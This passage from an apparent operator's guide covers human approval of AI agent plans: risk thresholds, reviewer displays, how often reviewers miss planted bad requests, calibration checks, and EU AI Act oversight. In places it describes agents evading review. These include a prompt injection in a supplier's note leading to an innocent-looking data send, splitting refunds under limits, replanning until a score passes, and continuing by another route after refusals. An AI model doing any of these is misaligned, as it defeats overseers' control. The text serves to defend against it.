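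Approval at the start is better if the first step is irreversible, if the early steps are expensive, or if nobody will be available later. For a large job, the operator may want one person to approve the scope at the start and another to check the facts at the pause.

A user study provides some evidence that checks in the middle of a task help. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) presents a model that places confirmation points where they minimise the expected total time, including the time to find an error, correct it and redo the work. In its study with 48 participants, 81 per cent preferred these checks to a single confirmation at the end, and tasks took 13.5 per cent less time. The study did not compare these checks with approval of the plan at the start, or measure the harm from irreversible actions.

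### Plans that need approval at any score

A plan that is very likely to succeed can still need approval, because the failure probability doesn't measure whether the agent is allowed to pursue its goal. If only a manager may approve refunds above €1,000, an agent that could issue a €5,000 refund correctly 99.9 per cent of the time still needs the manager's approval.

Irreversible actions should need review under a fixed rule, which protects the company if its estimate of the failure probability is wrong. The expected loss covers these actions in theory, but it depends on a very small probability that the operator can rarely verify. For example, a failure probability of 0.001 and a possible loss of €50,000 give an expected loss of €50, which justifies a €15 review. A log of 300 clean trials is compatible with a failure rate of almost 0.01, which would make the expected loss almost €500.

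*Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that an agent should stop and refer the decision to a person when a rule prohibits the action, when the action is irreversible, or when the agent can't tell whether the action is permitted. It would have the agent refer irreversible actions even if they seem to comply with every policy.

Taken literally, that rule is too broad for an accounts department. Nobody can unsend an email, so every invoice correction would need approval, including those where the review costs more than it saves. The rule should cover irreversible actions only if they could do serious damage. An accounts department might use these rules:

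| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading records, computing amounts, drafting text | No approval required by type |
| Refund of up to €500 to the account on file, standard email to the customer | Score and stakes decide |
| Refund above €500, or any payment to a new account | Always needs approval |
| Deleting records or changing access rights | Always needs approval |
| Payment without an invoice | Blocked, and a reviewer can't override it |

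The limits should apply to the whole plan, or an agent could avoid approval by splitting a €5,000 refund into ten payments of €500. Ordinary software should apply the rules to the actual amount and recipient just before the agent acts. If the agent classifies its own actions, the same reasoning error can make the score wrong and prevent the rule from applying.

Fixed limits are also useful within a score that combines several risks. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak, 2026) describes a system in which a language model rates each instruction to a household robot from 0 to 1 for ambiguity, for references to things that don't exist and for contradictions with the map of the home. The combined score weights these ratings by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If someone sends the robot to a piano that isn't there, the ratings might be 0, 0.9 and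 0, for a combined score of 0.36. At that score the robot would only ask a question, but a separate limit of 0.80 for missing objects makes it reject the instruction. The limits still depend on the language model's ratings being accurate.

### Run, ask, seek approval or replan

Stopping a plan helps only if the right response follows. *AgentAbstain* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request from a high-stakes one. "Clean up my Gmail" might mean archiving, deleting or unsubscribing, so the agent should ask which one the user means. If the request is clear but the action is irreversible and has serious consequences, the agent should ask for confirmation, decline, or do only the safe parts.

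Asking a question and seeking approval are different because they may involve different people. The customer knows which invoice she meant, but a refund above the agent's limit needs authorisation from a manager, who may not know which invoice that is. If the plan itself is bad, neither can help much, and the agent should make a new one.

The table compares the expected cost of the four responses for each of four invoice plans. A failure costs €100, a question €2, a review €15 and a new plan €1.

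| Plan | Failure probability | Run | Ask the customer | Seek approval | Replan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine correction | 0.098 | **€9.80** | €11.80 | €15.00 or more | €10.80 |
| Two possible invoices | 0.30 | €30 | **€5** | €39 | €31 |
| Difficult refund calculation | 0.30 | €30 | €32 | **€21** | €31 |
| Plan that omits the contract | 0.90 | €90 | €92 | €24 | **€10.80** |

Asking the question prevents 90 per cent of failures when there are two possible invoices, and none otherwise. The reviewer catches 20 per cent of failures with the two invoices, 80 per cent with the difficult calculation and 90 per cent when the plan omits the contract. Replanning turns the plan that omits the contract into a routine correction but doesn't help the others. The two plans with a failure probability of 0.30 need different responses, and the plan with the highest failure probability shouldn't go to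 a reviewer.

Few operators will have estimates for every cell, but they can apply the same reasoning in a fixed order:

1. If the plan contains a blocked action, the agent replans or declines the task.
2. If the request has several sensible readings that lead to different actions, or lacks a fact that the requester has, the agent asks.
3. If the plan contains an action that always needs approval, it goes to someone with the authority to approve it.
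4. If the failure probability is so high that a new plan would be cheaper than a review, the agent replans.
5. If a review has a positive value, the plan goes to a reviewer.
6. Otherwise, the plan runs.

A plan that has reached step 3 of this list may still be bad, so the operator may want the agent to improve it before a manager sees it. After any answer or change, the system should go through the list again, because the new plan may contain different actions. For example, an answer of "both invoices" could double the refund and take it over the limit.

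The operator should also limit how often the agent can replan. If the agent keeps proposing plans until one scores below the threshold, the plan that passes may be one whose risk the score underestimates. If the score wrongly passes one bad plan in ten, independently each time, an agent that submits five bad plans has a 41 per cent chance of getting at least one through. After one or two failed attempts, the task and the rejected plans should go to a person.

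## Running the approval step and checking that it works

Once a plan goes to a person, the agent has to wait, and the person needs enough information to judge the plan without redoing the work.

Cloud platforms can already pause a workflow for approval. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a common arrangement in which the workflow stops and issues a token, a code that identifies that particular hold. An approval application shows the request to a reviewer and then returns the token with the decision, and the workflow continues or ends. If the agent's user is also the approver, a simpler option is to return the proposed function and its values to the user's own application, which asks for a yes or no.

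### What the reviewer sees

AWS recommends saving the evidence before notifying the reviewer, including the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the possible consequences, and highlighting the key facts so that nobody has to read raw logs. If the invoice agent pauses just before the refund, the request might look like this:

| Part of the request | Invoice plan |
|---|---|
| Customer's own words | "You charged me €120 too much on my March invoice." |
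| Action awaiting approval | Pay €120 to the account on file for customer 4471 |
| Steps | Done: find record, read contract, compute refund. Still to do: issue refund, update ledger, email customer (drafts attached) |
| Weakest step | Finding the record |
| Shared inputs | Record 4471, which all six steps use |
| Irreversible actions | Refund and email |
| Reason for the hold | Estimated failure probability of 0.265, above the threshold of 0.15 |
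| Questions to answer | Does the customer number match the complaint? Does the amount match the contract? |

Finding the record counts as the weakest step because every later step fails if the record is wrong, so a reviewer with one minute should use it to check the customer number.

The approval request should give the reason for the hold as specifically as possible. A reviewer can check a reason such as "two customers have this name", but can't tell from a score of 0.265 what might be wrong. If a fixed rule caused the hold, such as a €500 limit on refunds, the request should name the rule, because the reviewer then has to decide whether to authorise the refund as well as whether it is correct.

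In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the contents of an approval request matter. In their main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send it. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable, so the request looks harmless to anyone who can't see where the file came from.

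Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
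| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The last two displays contained the same facts, and the adjusted difference between them was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval that includes zero. A summary of the effect may help, but the evidence is weak. The summary also depends on software that can work out the effect. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built for this purpose detected 89 per cent of violations in a separate test, and the summary would omit the rest.

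If the invoice reviewers made errors at these rates, the formula for imperfect reviewers would give a threshold of 0.40 with the short description and 0.28 with the summary.

A display can also make reviewers too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's steps and found that it increased users' confidence, especially when they were wrong. One possible reason is that the display put green check marks next to requirements, including some the agent had not met. The invoice request therefore lists its two checks as questions for the reviewer to answer.

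### Who decides, and how long the agent waits

The reviewer needs the authority to approve the action and access to the facts behind it. AWS suggests a single reviewer for low-risk changes, and stricter approval, possibly by several people, for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. At the invoice company, a clerk could approve refunds of up to €500 and a manager could approve larger ones.

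Silence from a reviewer should not count as approval. When a deadline passes, AWS recommends sending the request to a second reviewer or a manager, or falling back to a safe default, which is usually to block the action. The invoice request could go to a second clerk after two hours. If nobody answers within a day, the software would cancel the plan and tell the customer about the delay. The operator should choose the default separately for each kind of action, because blocking is sometimes unsafe. For example, delaying a freeze on a stolen bank card gives the thief more time to use it.

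The system should log who reviewed the request, when it was sent and answered, the exact action, the decision and any escalation. It should also keep the risk score and the information it was based on, because nobody can check the score later without that information.

### When a changed plan needs fresh approval

An approval should cover only the values the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking again if any of them change after the review. For the invoice plan, software can store the approved customer number, account and amount, and compare them with the actual payment just before it goes out.

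The plan needs fresh approval if:

- the agent changes the recipient, the amount, the record or the tool
- the agent adds an action, or moves an irreversible one earlier
- the situation changes during the wait, for example because a colleague has already paid the refund
- the approval has expired.

Correcting a spelling mistake in the ledger note doesn't need another review. Each approval should work only once. If the payment service times out after sending the money, an agent that reuses the approval could pay the €120 twice.

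A reviewer who refuses a request should be able to state whether the refusal applies to one action ("not this account") or to the whole purpose ("no refund for this customer"). In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a software practitioner described refusing several requests, only for the agent to continue by another route. The practitioner could no longer tell whether the agent was respecting the intended limit.

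If the agent returns with a revised plan, the reviewer should see the earlier refusal and what has changed. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a small exploratory study, found signs that refining a plan can increase people's trust without making them better at judging it.

Some companies also use standing approvals, which let future actions of the same kind run without review. AWS recommends limiting each one to a specific command, resource or set of values, making sure it can be revoked, and excluding high-risk actions. "Refunds of up to €50 to the account on file" would be a reasonable standing approval, but "all refunds" would remove human review from the most dangerous part of the plan.

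### How often reviewers catch a bad plan

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of plans. Neither figure measures how well users review, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval, and a user may reject a sound plan because they want something else.

A better test is to plant a bad request and measure how often reviewers catch it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 per cent of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At 13.6 per cent, no review would be worth its cost in the invoice example, where the reviewer has to stop at least 15 per cent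 of failing plans.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an automated check the default. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where none of their own code was at risk. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, but all of those commands were dangerous, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

A second check adds little when it misses mostly the same cases as the first. In the same data, the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed, so using both checks would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

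The usual explanation for poor reviewing is approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do.

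But fatigue can't explain all the mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action spent about eight seconds on each decision and approved 40 per cent of the seven. The approval rate was still 32 per cent excluding a harmless call to the airport.

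Another group first set rules for whole categories of action, which reduced the average number of requests from 18 to 11. Yet these participants approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions they saw. The groups are not fully comparable, because people who banned a category never saw its requests. Still, the result suggests that fewer requests do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

Reviewers also fail when they make an effort but check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

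Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, although they did some checking of their own in 65 cases. In 23 of those, the checking was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its code. In another five, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. They were confident in 79 per cent of the cases they got wrong, so a company can't find bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they are.

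A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. These groups are small, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

There is less evidence about people who review whole plans. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making payments. The study scored whether their trust matched the plan's quality. Scores averaged 0.03 to 0.27 for the three flawed plans and 0.75 to 0.97 for the three sound ones, which suggests that people trusted most plans, good or bad. Letting people edit the plans raised the quality of the worst one slightly, from 2.0 to about 2.4 out of 5, but lowered the quality of the three sound ones from 5.0 to between 4.3 and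 4.8.

### Why holding more plans can let more failures through

If reviewers become less careful as their workload grows, an operator can make the system less safe by holding more plans. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulates this with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

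With a capacity of 25, the simulated reviewer is right half the time at the 50th review and a fifth of the time from the 65th onwards. In a test with 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through when the system held every action for review, but only 42 per cent did when it held 64 per cent of the actions.

The same formula applies to a day with 200 invoice plans, 20 of which would fail. If the reviewer sees all 200 in random order, average reliability is 0.38 and the reviewer catches fewer than eight failures. If the system holds only the 40 riskiest plans for review, and these include half of the failures, average reliability is 0.94 and the reviewer catches about nine.

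This follows from the assumed decline in reliability, which Turan did not measure in people. Anthropic's figures suggest that real reviewers may miss most dangerous requests even when fresh. An operator should therefore measure how detection changes with workload before choosing a daily limit.

One way to reduce the workload is to let agents work freely in a sandbox, an isolated area where mistakes can't affect real systems. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent.

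### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, although it generally requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it.

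High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. The rule would not normally cover an agent that only corrects invoices, but it could cover one that also decides which consumers may buy on credit. The requirement was due to apply to these uses from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

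A company can't show that its oversight is effective just by keeping a log of approvals. If its reviewers catch one dangerous request in seven, the log will list the other six as approved, each with a reviewer's name and a time.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The operator also has to check whether the risk score is right, and an overall average is not enough. Suppose the company runs plans of three lengths, with the usual step success rate of 0.95 and the wrong record in 4 per cent of runs. The product estimate is too low for all three, and the error grows with plan length.

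| Steps in the plan | Predicted success (product estimate) | Observed success |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.930 |
| 6 | 0.735 | 0.902 |
| 12 | 0.540 | 0.847 |

This pattern suggests that steps fail together or that the agent repairs some of its errors. If observed success were instead below the prediction, and by more for longer plans, the step estimates would probably be too high.

The operator should also compare the score with a baseline that uses only the number of steps. For plans awaiting approval, the baseline can be the past success rate of plans of the same length. If the score predicts no better than this, the company gains nothing from estimating each step.

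Lin and colleagues made this comparison during runs. At each step, they multiplied together the agent's stated confidence levels for its actions so far and compared the product with a simple model that used only the number of steps taken and the step limit. The table shows the results for their HotpotQA questions and ALFWorld household tasks.

| Agent and task | Calibration error of the product | Calibration error of the step count | AUROC of the product | AUROC of the step count |
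|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.084 | 0.046 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.193 | 0.021 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.093 | 0.009 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

The product ranked runs better than the step count on HotpotQA. On the household tasks, it ranked them about equally well for Qwen and worse for Llama. Its probabilities were clearly less accurate on those tasks, but the difference in calibration on HotpotQA could be due to chance. Part of the product's ranking ability may come from counting steps.

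The agents also stated how likely the whole run was to succeed. On the household tasks, this forecast did worse than the step count on every measure. For Llama, the forecast's AUROC was 0.293, which means failed runs tended to get higher forecasts than successful ones.

The step count predicted success well on the household tasks because failing runs tended to continue until the step limit. The easiest type of task averaged 16 steps and succeeded 97 per cent of the time, while the hardest averaged 46 steps and succeeded 14 per cent of the time. On HotpotQA, two thirds of runs had exactly three steps, so the count was little help in predicting success.

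A fair baseline uses only what the operator knows when making the decision. On HotpotQA, adding the final length of the run raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.645, but nobody knows that length until the run is over. The baseline can include the number of steps in a proposed plan, because the operator can count them before approving it.

### Overconfidence late in a run

Predictions can be right on average but wrong at each stage. Lin and colleagues subtracted the observed success rate from the agent's average forecast for the whole run, so a positive number means overconfidence.

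| Agent and task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident late in the run, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. This is partly because the agents don't lower their forecasts enough as the successful runs finish. The two Qwen models' early forecasts were too low, so an overall average would hide much of the problem. The operator should therefore report the difference between forecast and actual success for each stage, with its sign and the number of runs.

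The results differed for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger commercial model. It answered 72 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, against Qwen's 66 per cent, but its forecasts had twice Qwen's calibration error, at 0.248. Its runs were so short that the step count ranked them no better than chance (AUROC 0.495). The stated forecast and the product both ranked runs better, but their calibration errors were more than 0.2 higher than the baseline's. An operator therefore can't assume that a more capable model will have better calibrated confidence, or that the best signal for one agent will be the best for another.

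### Outcomes that the approval step hides

All these comparisons depend on how each plan would have turned out without a review, which is unknown if a reviewer stops or changes the plan.

Suppose the system holds 200 plans for review, with an average predicted failure probability of 0.25. Reviewers stop 40 and approve the other 160 unchanged, of which 8 fail. If all 40 stopped plans would have failed, the failure rate without review would have been 48 in 200, or 0.24, and the score is accurate. If none would have failed, the rate would have been 0.04, and the score is far too high. The log is the same in both cases, so reviewers can't use it alone to tell whether the score is accurate.

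Fitting a new score to this log can lead to more bad plans running without review. Reviewers had removed many of the bad plans, and only 5 per cent of the approved ones failed, so the new score would treat plans of this kind as safe. Lin and colleagues recommend either turning off controls like this review during an evaluation or correcting for how they select the data.

Before using the score, the company can run a trial in which it logs the score for several weeks without acting on it. Plans that would have been held because of their score run anyway, so the company can check the score against their outcomes. Fixed rules should stay in force, so a refund above the limit still needs approval. If 200 plans have a failure probability of 0.265, running them unreviewed costs €11.50 more per plan than a perfect review would, or €2,300 in total. For more dangerous plans, the company can run the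 trial in a copy of its systems.

After the trial, the system can let a small random share of held plans run without review, as long as a failure would do little harm. If it releases one in 20 of the held plans that involve refunds under €50, each failure among them represents about 20 that would occur if every plan in that group ran. The system must choose the plans at random, because reviewers would naturally release the ones that looked safest.

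**Random audits of plans that ran.** Some failures go unnoticed, such as a mistaken refund that the customer doesn't report. An auditor should check a random sample of completed plans against the original documents. The sample can include more plans from just below the threshold if the calculation corrects for this. Suppose 600 plans had low scores and 200 had scores just below the threshold. The auditor checks 30 of the first group and finds one failure, then checks 50 of the second and finds five. Each audited plan represents 20 plans in the first group and 4 in the second, so the estimated total is 1 × 20 + 5 × 4 = 40 failures in 800 plans, or 5 per cent. Dividing the six failures by the 80 audited plans, without the correction, would give 7.5 per cent. Both figures are rough, because failures this rare need much larger samples.

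The company can measure how well reviewers do by occasionally inserting a plan with a known error, as Anthropic did with commands. The software must make sure that a planted plan never runs, even if the reviewer approves it. Telling reviewers the result afterwards may help them improve. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28 per cent of hidden defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how they had done, though practice alone could explain the change.

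### Symptoms, causes and fixes

Most of these measurements become out of date when the model changes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that moving to a larger model in the same family could make confidence either more or less accurate. After changing the model, the prompt or an important tool, the operator should rerun the trial and recalibrate the score. In the meantime, the operator should hold more plans for approval if reviewers have time.

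| Symptom | Likely cause | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Plans succeed more often than predicted, especially long ones | Steps fail together, or the agent repairs its errors | Add a term for the shared cause, or estimate whole-run success |
| Plans fail more often than predicted, especially long ones | Step estimates are overconfident or come from isolated tests | Recalibrate them on complete runs |
| Predictions are right on average but too high late in the run | One correction covers all stages | Correct each stage separately, or add the step count to the model |
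| The score ranks plans no better than the number of steps | Every step has the same rate, or stated confidence contains little information | Use the step count, or fit a model to other features of the plan |
| Reviewers approve almost everything within seconds | Most held plans are good, or reviewers have stopped reading | Plant bad plans; if reviewers catch them, raise the threshold, and if not, hold fewer plans and improve the request |
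| Reviewers reject many good plans | The request lacks evidence, or the reviewer lacks the relevant knowledge | Show the source documents, or choose another reviewer |
| Held plans rarely fail | Reviewers stop the bad ones, or the score is too high | Release a random share of low-stakes plans |
| Audits find failures among plans with low scores | The score misses a shared cause, or the threshold is too high | Trace the failures to their first error, then correct the score or the threshold |
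| The agent does something the reviewer didn't approve | The approval isn't tied to exact values | Compare the values just before each action |
| Requests often expire unanswered | The system holds more plans than reviewers can handle | Raise the threshold or add reviewers |
| Results change suddenly after an update | The estimates describe the old agent | Run a new trial and recalibrate |
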